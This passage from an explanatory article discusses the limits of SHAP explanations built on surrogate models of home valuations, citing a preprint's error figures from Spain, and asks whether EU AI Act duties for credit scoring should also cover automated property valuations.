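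Suppose a professional values a flat at €250,000 and the surrogate predicts €300,000. SHAP can divide the surrogate's figure exactly among location, floor area and the other features, but it can't explain the €50,000 difference. The owner would receive an explanation of the surrogate's prediction rather than of the professional's valuation. The 55.5% is therefore evidence about what matters across the whole portfolio, but only weak evidence about why one flat got its value.

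When the researchers tested the surrogate on a whole province left out of its training data, its error was two to four times as large as in tests on randomly chosen homes. A model that relies so much on location probably can't estimate the price level of a province missing from its training data. A validator who looked only at the random test would greatly overestimate how reliable the explanations are in such a province.

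These figures don't show that every surrogate fails. Professionals may consider things the data leave out, such as a view or a damp wall, and two of them may disagree about the same flat. A surrogate should be able to imitate an AVM much more closely, because an AVM always gives the same answer for the same data, and a vendor could run it on millions of homes to train the surrogate. But a surrogate that matches the AVM well on average may still be far off for one home. Anyone who gives a borrower an explanation based on a surrogate should show both models' figures for that home, and withhold the explanation if the figures are far apart.

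The preprint also compared two existing valuations for each of 1,107 homes in Barcelona and Madrid: a broker's opinion produced in an automated style and a reference value from the bank. The median gap was 15%, or €45,000 on a €300,000 home. Most of the difference was specific to individual properties and followed no systematic pattern. Learning that there are two valuations may be more useful to owners of such homes than an explanation of either one.

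### Whether a home valuation is like a credit score

The EU's AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses, but it doesn't name home valuation. One argument for treating the two alike is that a person can lose a mortgage because of either a low credit score or a low home valuation from a model, and may be equally unable to find out why. Both kinds of model can also repeat past discrimination in new decisions. A lender could avoid the stricter duties by keeping its credit model simple and relying more on an opaque valuation.

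The case against a right to an explanation is that a valuation judges a building, not whether a particular person will repay a loan, and uses less personal data. Later sales reveal many valuation errors, and a borrower can often get a second opinion from an appraiser, whereas nobody can determine an applicant's true chance of default by inspection. EU mortgage law also separates the two assessments by barring lenders from judging a borrower's creditworthiness mainly on the home being worth more than the loan.

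These differences justify different tests, but not telling the borrower less. A lender could disclose the recorded features of the home, the nearest comparable sales and the expected range of error without revealing the vendor's formula. The borrower would then know whether to correct the floor area, point to a better comparable sale or pay for an appraisal.
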